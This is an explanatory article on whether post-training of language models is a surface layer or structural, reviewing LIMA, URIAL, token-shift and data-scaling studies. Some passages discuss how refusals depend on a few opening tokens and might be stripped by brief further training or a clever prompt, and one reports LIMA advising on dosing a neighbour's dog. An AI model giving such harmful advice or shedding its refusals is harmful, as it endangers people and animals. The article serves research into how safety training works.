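# Whether Post-Training Is a Surface Layer or a Structural Part of a Language Model

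## The four training stages and what each one optimises

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing time, the network learns to predict text from a very large collection of web pages, papers and computer code. This produces the base model. In post-training, developers train the same network further so that it follows instructions, gives answers people prefer and refuses harmful requests. A post-trained model answers a question, while a base model may instead continue with more questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions.

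Researchers disagree about what post-training does to the network. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later training teaches it a format for answering. Others hold that post-training changes how the whole model works. This matters in practice because developers rely on post-training to make models refuse certain requests. If it adds only a thin layer, a little further training or a clever prompt might remove those refusals.

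### Pretraining

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares this forecast with the token that did come next, and lowers the following quantity, the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ is the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine the network's behaviour; x_t is the token at position t, and x_{<t} is everything before it. A position adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula is the same for a physics paper and a forum quarrel, whether or not the text is true, helpful or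 decent, and the model gets better at continuing both.

The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, has documented the process in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories. Two shorter stages of base-model training followed. The first, called "midtraining", used 100 billion tokens with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question answering, and the second used 50 or 100 billion tokens from a mix rich in long documents. Base-model training took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights. The first round of post-training took about nine days.

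Midtraining makes the boundary between pretraining and post-training less clear. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare for post-training, and the smaller model's score on their suite of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during this stage. So a recent base model may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. How much a base model differs from its post-trained version depends partly on where the developer chose to divide the two phases.

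### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example prompts with example answers. A chat template, a set of special tokens, marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with x for the prompt and y for the example answer. (The letter π is the custom in this literature for a model that one regards as a policy for choosing answers.) It is the pretraining loss again. The text has changed, and the sum usually runs over the answer's tokens alone, so that the model learns to write answers and not prompts. In ordinary SFT the training procedure may also adjust every weight that pretraining adjusted. Nothing in the mathematics confines the change to some outer part of the network, though nothing guarantees that the change will be deep either.

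The amount of data varies widely. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used 939,344 prompts covering general chat, mathematics, code, many languages and precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They generally kept existing answers written by a person or a leading model, and generated most of the missing ones with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training their smallest model on two passes over this data took six hours on 32 processors. Although both groups call the procedure supervised fine-tuning, a finding about one may not apply to the other.

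After SFT, the model answers in the manner of its examples. But SFT raises the probability of only one answer per prompt and lowers the probability of every other answer, including those that were just as good. The model gets no information about which alternatives were nearly right and which were terrible.

### Preference optimisation

Comparisons supply some of that information. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Each entry in a preference dataset therefore holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Often another model judges the answers. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues sampled answers from four models for each prompt and had GPT-4o grade them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They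 used the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and chose the rejected one at random from the lower-scoring answers. They trained their smallest model on 271,409 such pairs.

The older way to use these pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, begins by training a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, ties scores to choices:

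$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a coin toss. An advantage of 1 means that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

Next, developers train the language model to earn a high reward without straying far from where it started:

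$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

The reference model π_ref is normally the model after SFT. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is calculated by sampling answers from the new model, dividing each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

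This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer 2% of the time, and that answer scores 1 point while every alternative scores 0. If β is 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, which raises them from 2:98 to roughly 3:1 and its probability to about 75%. The divergence penalty keeps the probability from going higher. The objective is 0.02 for the reference model and about 0.27 for the optimal policy, but it would fall back to 0.22 if the answer's probability were pushed to 100%, because the penalty would increase by more than the reward. The result is very sensitive to β.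 The same answer would reach only 5% at β = 1 and would exceed 99% at β = 0.1.

The change looks much smaller at the level of individual tokens. A model generates an answer one token at a time, so the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Raising the probability of a hundred-token answer from 2% to 75%, a factor of about 38, takes an average relative increase of less than 4% in each token's probability.

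An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero in the exact solution, whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies that probability. Real models give every string of tokens a nonzero probability, but it can be very small. With the same reward advantage and β, a one-in-a-billion answer would rise to about one in seven million, still too rare to appear in practice. The formula doesn't fully describe actual training, because it assumes that the probabilities for each prompt can change independently. In a network, the same weights serve every prompt, so training on one problem also shifts the answers to others.

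Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Take logarithms in the solution and rearrange, and the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, being a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference. Substituting the difference into that formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs:

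$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)\big], \qquad d_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here d_w is the log-ratio of the preferred answer, meaning its log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model, and d_l is the same for the rejected answer. Each step raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss no longer has a separate KL penalty because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference model in the formula serves the same purpose. The loss depends only on the gap between d_w and d_l, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls faster.

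DPO is popular largely because it needs little compute. When Lambert and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, DPO took about four hours on one machine, while reinforcement learning took about 28 hours on two. DPO also scored slightly higher on average. For the released models, they used a variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer, to counter judges' tendency to favour long answers.

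Lambert and colleagues then added a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the KL-regularised objective but replaces the reward model with a program that gives 10 points if a mathematics answer is correct or a formatting demand is met, and nothing otherwise. The training set held 29,946 prompts. For the smallest model, β was 0.05. Under the exact solution, these settings multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(200), so a fully optimised model would get every training problem right if it had any realistic chance of solving it at all. Real runs end well before that. Lambert and colleagues stopped at an intermediate checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and found that average scores across their tests usually fell as the model moved further from its starting point. The exact solution shows the direction of training but is a poor guide to where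 a run ends, and by itself it cannot settle whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more likely.

### Safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. In the published recipes, it is largely a share of the data in the other stages rather than a separate last step, and it uses their losses with no added term for safety. In SFT, some examples have a refusal as the target response, and in preference optimisation, the safer of two answers can be the preferred one.

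Safety prompts make up just under 12% of the Tülu 3 SFT mix (110,983 of 939,344) and about 4% of the SFT mix for the smaller reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (89,642 of 2,268,468). The Tülu 3 safety prompts include plainly harmful requests, adversarial ones that disguise the harm, and harmless ones that look alarming, which are there to stop the model from refusing too much. Lambert and colleagues also included safety prompts in the pool they used to create preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues had only 13 safety prompts among their 1,000, with handwritten answers that declined and explained why. Their model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

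When they left this share of the data out of SFT, the average on their safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed roughly the same. The data clearly matters, and its effect is fairly specific to safety. But the model still scored 74.7 without it, so a good part of the cautious behaviour must have come from either the general assistant examples or the base model.

### The parts of the network, and two ways to study them

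Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest Llama 3.1 model), and each layer adds to a running list of numbers for that token. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. For instance, a head might link a pronoun to the name it stands for. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the result at each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, differ with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Post-training changes the weights, but much of the evidence about its effects comes from activations.

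A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to find out what information they carry, for example whether a prompt is harmful. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point in the network, but not that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular internal activation by replacing it with its value from another run and checking whether the output changes. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that drop a correct answer when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B." They ran each question with and without the hint, then copied the output of a single attention head from the run without the hint into the run with it. If the model returns to the correct answer, that head was helping to carry the hint's influence. They also patched randomly chosen heads as a control,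 since any change to a network's activations may alter its answer.

### Model families with a checkpoint for every stage

For a long time outsiders could mostly compare only a base model with a finished product, so they couldn't tell which stage had caused a given difference. Some developers now publish a checkpoint after each stage. The two families researchers use most for this purpose, Tülu 3 and OLMo, come from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. OLMo is open from pretraining onward. The first release, in *OLMo* (2024), included the weights after SFT and again after DPO. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) published the full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) also draws on Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model whose developers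 put reinforcement learning before DPO, so the order of the stages is not fixed. In the table, 8B means 8 billion weights.

| Family | Sizes | Published post-training checkpoints, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7B | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 7B | RLVR straight from the base model |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |

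Researchers can use such a series to find the stage at which a behaviour appears, or to run one checkpoint with activations from its neighbour, as Gupta and colleagues did with attention patterns. But each stage changes the data and the loss together, so a difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints might come from either. Most of these models are also small by 2026 standards, and the companies with the largest models rarely publish a comparable series.

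### Four questions inside one

Whether post-training is a surface layer or a structural part of the model is really four questions, which people often run together.

Whether post-training is a surface layer or a structural part of the model involves four questions. The first is how much post-training adds. Researchers can measure this as KL divergence from the base model, as distance between the two sets of weights, or as tasks the model could not do before, and these measures can disagree. The second is whether the change is confined to a few layers or attention heads or spread throughout the network. The third is how far its effects extend, both within an answer (past the opening words of a refusal, for example) and to situations unlike the training examples. The fourth is how easily the change is lost under further training or an unusual prompt.

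Answering "yes" to one of these questions does not settle the others. The answer that went from 2% to 75% needed only a slight shift at each token, so a change can be small by one measure and still decide what the user sees. A change could also affect every layer yet disappear after brief training on other data. Zhou and colleagues got good answers after training on 1,000 examples, which shows how little data it takes to bring the behaviour out, but not where in the network the change occurred or how long it would last.

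## The view that post-training is a surface layer

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, a model gains its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, and post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used". A subdistribution is one part of the range of text that a base model can already produce. A base model can continue an advert or an exam paper as readily as a patient answer to a question. On this view, post-training teaches it to give patient answers consistently.

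They predict that if post-training mostly teaches style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough. A failure with few examples would have counted against the hypothesis, but a success doesn't prove it, because a small dataset might also cause a large change inside the network.

The wording is also vague. "Almost entirely" isn't quantified, and it's unclear whether refusing a request counts as a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make the claim measurable, but most of the evidence is older and concerns the vaguer version.

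### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues built their training set to test the prediction. They took 750 examples from community websites (Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction) and 50 from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts with answers in a uniform style. They then trained LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on these examples and called the result LIMA.

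In the main test, each model answered 300 prompts once, and crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with a rival's. For each prompt, they chose the better answer or said that neither was significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, then the leading model, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a model trained from the same base on 52,000 examples. In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-weight model, using up to sixteen times as much data from one source did not improve the answers, but training on more varied prompts and better answers did.

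The dialogue result is perhaps the most persuasive. The 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in ten live conversations LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the training set and retrained from the base model. Failures dropped to 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so Zhou and colleagues infer that the model had learned this in pretraining.

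The evaluation is thin, however. The 43% includes ties, so the workers found GPT-4's answer significantly better in the other 57%. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the writers of the test prompts had been in contact with the writers of the training prompts. They ran no standard tests of knowledge, mathematics or code. Crowd workers comparing two answers can easily see which is clearer and friendlier, but they may well miss a factual error. Such a test favours a model that has learned mainly style, so it is a weak test of whether style is all that post-training needs to teach.

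The small dataset looks least sufficient on safety. LIMA answered 80% of the 30 sensitive prompts safely, and it was more likely to answer unsafely when the user's bad intent was implicit. When one user asked for something to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog that would "look natural", LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing guidelines. Zhou and colleagues report no such safety check for the rival models, so the 80% can't be compared with theirs. They concede that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can often produce a weak answer. Whether this refutes the prediction depends on what "enough" means. The 1,000 examples did much to make LIMA a useful general assistant, but unsafe answers to one in five sensitive prompts would be a failure for a developer who needs refusals to hold up against people trying to get round them.

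### Counting the tokens that change

LIMA's success is only indirect evidence. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change directly, by comparing the base model with the post-trained model one token at a time. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the post-trained model a prompt and let it write a whole answer, always taking its most probable next token.
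2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the prompt and all the answer's tokens up to that point.
3. Rank every token in the vocabulary by the probability the base model gives it, and find the rank of the token that the post-trained model chose.
4. Call the position "unshifted" if the rank is 1, "marginal" if it is 2 or 3, and "shifted" if it is lower than that.

They did this for 1,000 prompts. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and the chosen token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. For three pairs of 7-billion-weight models, they reported that between 5% and 7% of positions were shifted, though the 92.2% average implies a share closer to 8%. The shares were similar across the three pairs, even though one of the post-trained models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback and the other two only through supervised fine-tuning.

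The shifted tokens were mostly what Lin and colleagues call stylistic. Many were words that open an answer or connect its parts, such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and the start of "Remember", while others belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a breed of dog, the base model's top-ranked token matched the post-trained model's output at "Chihuahua" and at the figures for the animal's weight and length. Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge comes from the base model and that post-training adds an assistant's manner.

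*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats the procedure on reasoning and mathematics problems, using models with newer training, and reports similar counts. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. The shifts were considerably smaller after training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

But these percentages are easy to misread, because at every position the base model is given the post-trained model's words. If the base model would have produced a different token, the procedure records one disagreement and continues from the post-trained model's token. The percentages therefore don't measure how far the text would diverge if the base model continued from its own tokens.

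Suppose a user asks how to get through a neighbour's locked door. The post-trained model answers with thirty tokens that begin "I cannot help with that", while the base model would have begun with "First" and given instructions. The two might disagree only at the first two tokens, because once "I cannot" is in place, a refusal is by far the most likely continuation for both models. In that case, 28 of the 30 tokens, or 93%, would count as unshifted, even though the base model on its own would have told the user how to break in. Lin and colleagues found that the difference between the two models shrinks as an answer goes on, which matters particularly for refusals because their first few tokens can largely determine the rest.

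A rough calculation shows how quickly the two models' answers would diverge if each model generated its own text. If disagreements fell at random, a base model that matches 77.7% of the time would have a 0.6% chance of matching twenty tokens in a row. Even with 99% agreement, the chance of an identical 200-token answer would be only 13%. Many of the differences would be harmless changes of wording, but a count of disagreements doesn't separate these from differences that change the whole answer.

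Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated. Changing only a small number of tokens doesn't mean that the rule for choosing them is simple.

Researchers can test how much the few changed tokens matter by swapping them between models. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-weight base model with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, the base and trained models' next-token probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under a stricter one. The team then replaced a small fraction of the base model's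 tokens with the trained model's choices as the base model wrote solutions, and accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. When they put a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions, accuracy fell to the base model's level.

Both sides can cite this experiment. Those who think post-training is a surface layer can note that the base model wrote nearly all of a good solution, and that training mostly moved probability among tokens the base model already considered likely. Critics can answer that the ability to solve the problem lay in picking the right token at the few places where it mattered. The experiment also casts doubt on sorting words into style and content, because a word's importance depends on its role at that point in the solution. "The" was one of the most frequent words at positions where the models diverged strongly, yet the two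 models agreed at most of its occurrences.

The rule for changing tokens may therefore be simpler for some tasks than for others. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reproduces an earlier experiment called nudging, in which a 70-billion-weight base model writes the answer and a post-trained model with 8 billion weights supplies a single word whenever the larger model's top choice has a low probability. A few stylistic words were enough to give the base model the concentrated, predictable output of a post-trained one. The rule for when to step in is very simple, although the small model that supplies the words was itself post-trained. In mathematics, the same rule would miss some changes, because the Qwen team found that the more permissive of their two recipes also changed tokens that the base model had been confident about. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much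 of the difference between base and chat models is superficial, but argues that reasoning ability may be less so.

### A prompt in place of training

If a base model lacks only an assistant's manner, the right prompt should supply it without any change to the model's weights. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt and named the method URIAL. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three example questions with answers. They wrote each answer to engage with the question, usually go through numbered points, and end with a short summary. In one example, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, comforts the user and suggests something better.

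They tested the method on 1,000 prompts, and OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The base version of Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral, averaged 4.63 with the prompt, while Mistral's fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. The base version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 averaged 4.74 with the prompt, and its fine-tuned version averaged 4.67. The weaker 7-billion-weight Llama 2 averaged 4.33 with the prompt, slightly below its chat version's 4.47.

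The safety scores changed the most. The larger Llama 2 base model scored 1.50 for safety with a bare question-and-answer template, and 4.88 with the assistant description and a single example about renewable energy. The prompt contained no example of a refusal, though the description included a statement that the assistant could decline some requests. Evidently, the base model could already predict, to some extent, what a cautious assistant would write.

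Lin and colleagues expect that prompting may not be able to replace training for coding, mathematics and work as an autonomous agent. Some of their evidence also fits poorly with the idea that post-training changes only style. When asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, the prompted Mistral base model correctly gave the new name, while the fine-tuned version answered that there had been no change. They also cite earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning on one dataset cut a Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3. A change in format alone would not turn right answers into wrong ones. These results can't settle whether the training removed the knowledge from the network or, as a defender of the surface-layer view could argue, only made it harder to retrieve.

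The larger problem is that the prompt did less well on a test Lin and colleagues had not created. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested the prompt on MT-Bench, an established test in which the user asks a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10. They compared nine base models using the prompt with the developers' fine-tuned versions of the same models. The fine-tuned version had the higher average score in all nine pairs. The table shows five of these pairs.

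| Base model | First answer, prompted | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, prompted | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting the base model scored higher than fine-tuning on the first answer only for Mistral-7B v0.1 and the larger Llama 2, both of which were in the original study. The early success may therefore be partly due to weak fine-tuned versions. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the prompted 70-billion-weight model gained 0.1 points on the first answer, while the fine-tuned one gained about 1.6. It seems that developers had become much better at post-training and that the prompt could not reproduce what they had added.

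The follow-up scores overstate the gap somewhat, because the three examples in the prompt are all single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended those examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. It reached 6.71 when they kept the original examples and added three two-turn examples from a high-quality dataset. Meta's fine-tuned version scored 7.73. Adding more single-exchange examples improved the first answer, but the gains levelled off after ten to thirty.

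They also gave a base model the same examples, once in the prompt and once as training data. With Mistral-7B v0.2 and up to about 50 examples, the two methods did almost equally well on first answers. On follow-ups, training was clearly better, even though none of the examples contained a follow-up, and long prompts made the model worse than the plain base model. Prompting seems to have made the model copy the single-exchange form of the examples too closely. The advantage of training is hard to explain if post-training does nothing more than a good prompt does.

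Another finding by Zhao and colleagues supports the surface view. Lin and colleagues had generated answers by always choosing the most probable token and penalising repetition. When Zhao and colleagues used these settings without any examples, the Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers, against 7.00 with the full prompt. Much of what looks like an inability to follow instructions is apparently a tendency to ramble and repeat when tokens are drawn at random. The fine-tuned model did well under nearly any settings, which suggests that part of what post-training provides is reliability.

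### Recovering a post-trained model's answers

A base model's good score under a prompt doesn't show that it gives the same answers as its post-trained version. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether a base model can give the same answers. They used Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, and open-ended questions such as requests for advice and questions about scientific controversies.

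Lake and colleagues began with a well-known side effect of post-training, that a model's answers to the same question become more alike. On the controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two answers rose from 0.17 for the Llama 2 base model to 0.36 for the chat version. (The measure divides the number of word stems that two answers share by the number that appear in either.) What the base model mentioned and the chat model left out was mostly unhelpful, so post-training does not seem to have suppressed much useful information. The chat model's answers were also far longer, and where the base model argued "yes" in one sample and "no" in another, the chat model tended to give both sides in one answer. The researchers interpret this as filtering and combining what the base model could already produce.

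Then they tried to get the chat model's answers out of the base model by prompting alone. They started with the URIAL examples, replaced the human-written answers with the chat model's, and then chose examples similar to the question being asked. In the version that gave the base model the most help, the prompt also contained a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question. They drew five answers from the base model and kept the one closest to the chat model's. On the advice-style questions, the overlap reached 0.33, compared with an average of 0.34 between two answers from the chat model. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

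Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently bring out a capacity, the capacity is in the model. This is reasonable when the prompt sets only the tone. But a summary of the answer supplies much of its content, including the choice of what to cover, which is part of what post-training might have taught. Success with a summary therefore doesn't show that the base model could have chosen the content without one. Lake and colleagues also compare the best of five samples with an average, which favors the base model. The experiment is good evidence that a base model can write the chat model's answers when shown what should be in them, but weaker evidence that post-training added nothing.

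### Instruction following without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues tested training methods that should not work, rather than looking for the best substitute for ordinary fine-tuning. They found that many of these methods did work.

In their first experiment, they trained models on the LIMA answers with every instruction deleted. This can teach a model what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which question. A judge model then compared the results with those of ordinary fine-tuning on the full examples, where 50% would mean equal quality. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 won 43.3% of comparisons after training on answers alone, while the base model won 2.4%. So the link between questions and answers must come largely from pretraining. They also tested this directly. Given an instruction, the base model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer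 to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar result with prompts. When they deleted the questions from the URIAL examples and kept the answers, the first-answer score of Llama 3.1 8B fell only slightly, from 6.95 to 6.83.

Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on a single narrow task each. Llama 2 won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests after training on 571 poems, and 23.7% after training on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The poetry model did not answer everything in verse. The mathematics model gave ordinary replies to ordinary questions but ended them with four hash signs and a number, as in its training examples. A model trained on records of chess games, however, replied to almost everything with a chess game and won only 2.1%.

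Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instruction data, which would make these results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the training experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining. Its win rate was 43.7% after training on answers alone and 30.3% after training on the mathematics problems, compared with 4.7% for the base version.

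Finally, they tried to meet their own chess-engine objection by writing down a simple rule for which tokens to change. They multiplied the base model's probability for each word w, given the preceding text x, by a factor that depends on a score r:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; e^{\,r(w,x)}$$

Handwritten scores can adjust a base model's word probabilities in the same way that a learned reward does in the exact solution for preference optimisation. A score of 4 multiplies a word's odds against an unscored word by about 55. Three rules set the scores. The first makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, the second raises or lowers the scores of fifteen words by fixed amounts, and the third penalises any word already used. The fifteen words include "I" and "We", which the base model tended to use when refusing harmless requests. With these rules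 and no further training, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one rule cut this to between 10% and 16%.

This is better evidence for the surface view than the token count, because it shows that the rule itself can be simple, but the improvement was modest. With the rules, the model did about as well as it did after training on poems or mathematics, well short of the 50% that would match ordinary fine-tuning on a thousand examples. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. They also adjusted the rules by hand until the model did well on a set of practice questions, so they supplied some of the knowledge of what a good answer looks like.

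They also warn that a base model fine-tuned for one narrow job will probably follow many other kinds of instructions too, so developers should test it for safety as they would a general chatbot.

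## The view that post-training reshapes the model

Most of the evidence for the surface view comes from tests of general conversation, where people or other models pick the answer they prefer. Critics of that view look at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On these tasks, models keep improving long after they have learned the expected format. The critics argue that the improvement should stop early if post-training taught only format.

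### More examples keep helping

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) interpreted the hypothesis more strictly than Zhou and colleagues had worded it. On their reading, all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and a small number of examples brings the model to its best performance on a task.

To test these claims, they fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, starting with 100 examples and increasing to the full dataset. The tasks were school mathematics problems from GSM8K (7,500 examples), questions that take two steps to answer (2,700), programming (10,000), and following precise instructions, for which they tried two training sets (5,000 and 15,000). They scored every task with a standard test rather than judges' preferences.

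Scores rose with the amount of data roughly as a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here P is the score in percent, D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Under this formula, multiplying the data by a given factor multiplies the score by a fixed factor, however much data the model has already been trained on. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives 35.5% after 100 examples, 48.0% after 1,000 and 62.4% after all 7,500. Ten times the data multiplies the score by 1.35, and twice the data by 1.09.

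The curve does not plateau, but each further point takes more examples. The first 900 examples after the initial 100 add about 12 points, and the next 6,500 add about 14. The formula must fail eventually, because it would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples and then keep rising.

The constants differ a good deal between tasks. The table gives the scores on the fitted curves for Llama 3 8B.

| Task | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Relative gain from ten times the data |
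|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35.5 | 48.0 | 35% |
| Two-step questions | 20.9 | 28.1 | 34% |
| Precise instructions, more demanding training set | 45.7 | 55.5 | 21% |
| Precise instructions, general training set | 38.5 | 42.9 | 12% |
| Programming | 33.0 | 36.4 | 10% |

Mathematics and two-step questions fit the critics' case best. In programming, after a model has seen 100 examples, the next 900 add only about three points, which is close to what the surface view predicts. The curves are approximate. In a separate comparison, Raghavendra and colleagues measured 36% on two-step questions after 1,000 examples, where the curve gives 28%, though that test had only 100 questions.

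Pretraining still matters a great deal in these results. Models that started out better at a task stayed better at every amount of data. On the fitted curves, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reaches 53% in mathematics after 100 examples, and the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 2,500 examples to match it.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

A rising score doesn't rule out the surface view, because the model might only be learning the format. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore collected the wrong answers that Llama 3 models gave before post-training, after 100 examples, after 1,000 and after the full set. GPT-4o labelled each one for format and reasoning errors, and in mathematics also for arithmetic errors. Format errors fell within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

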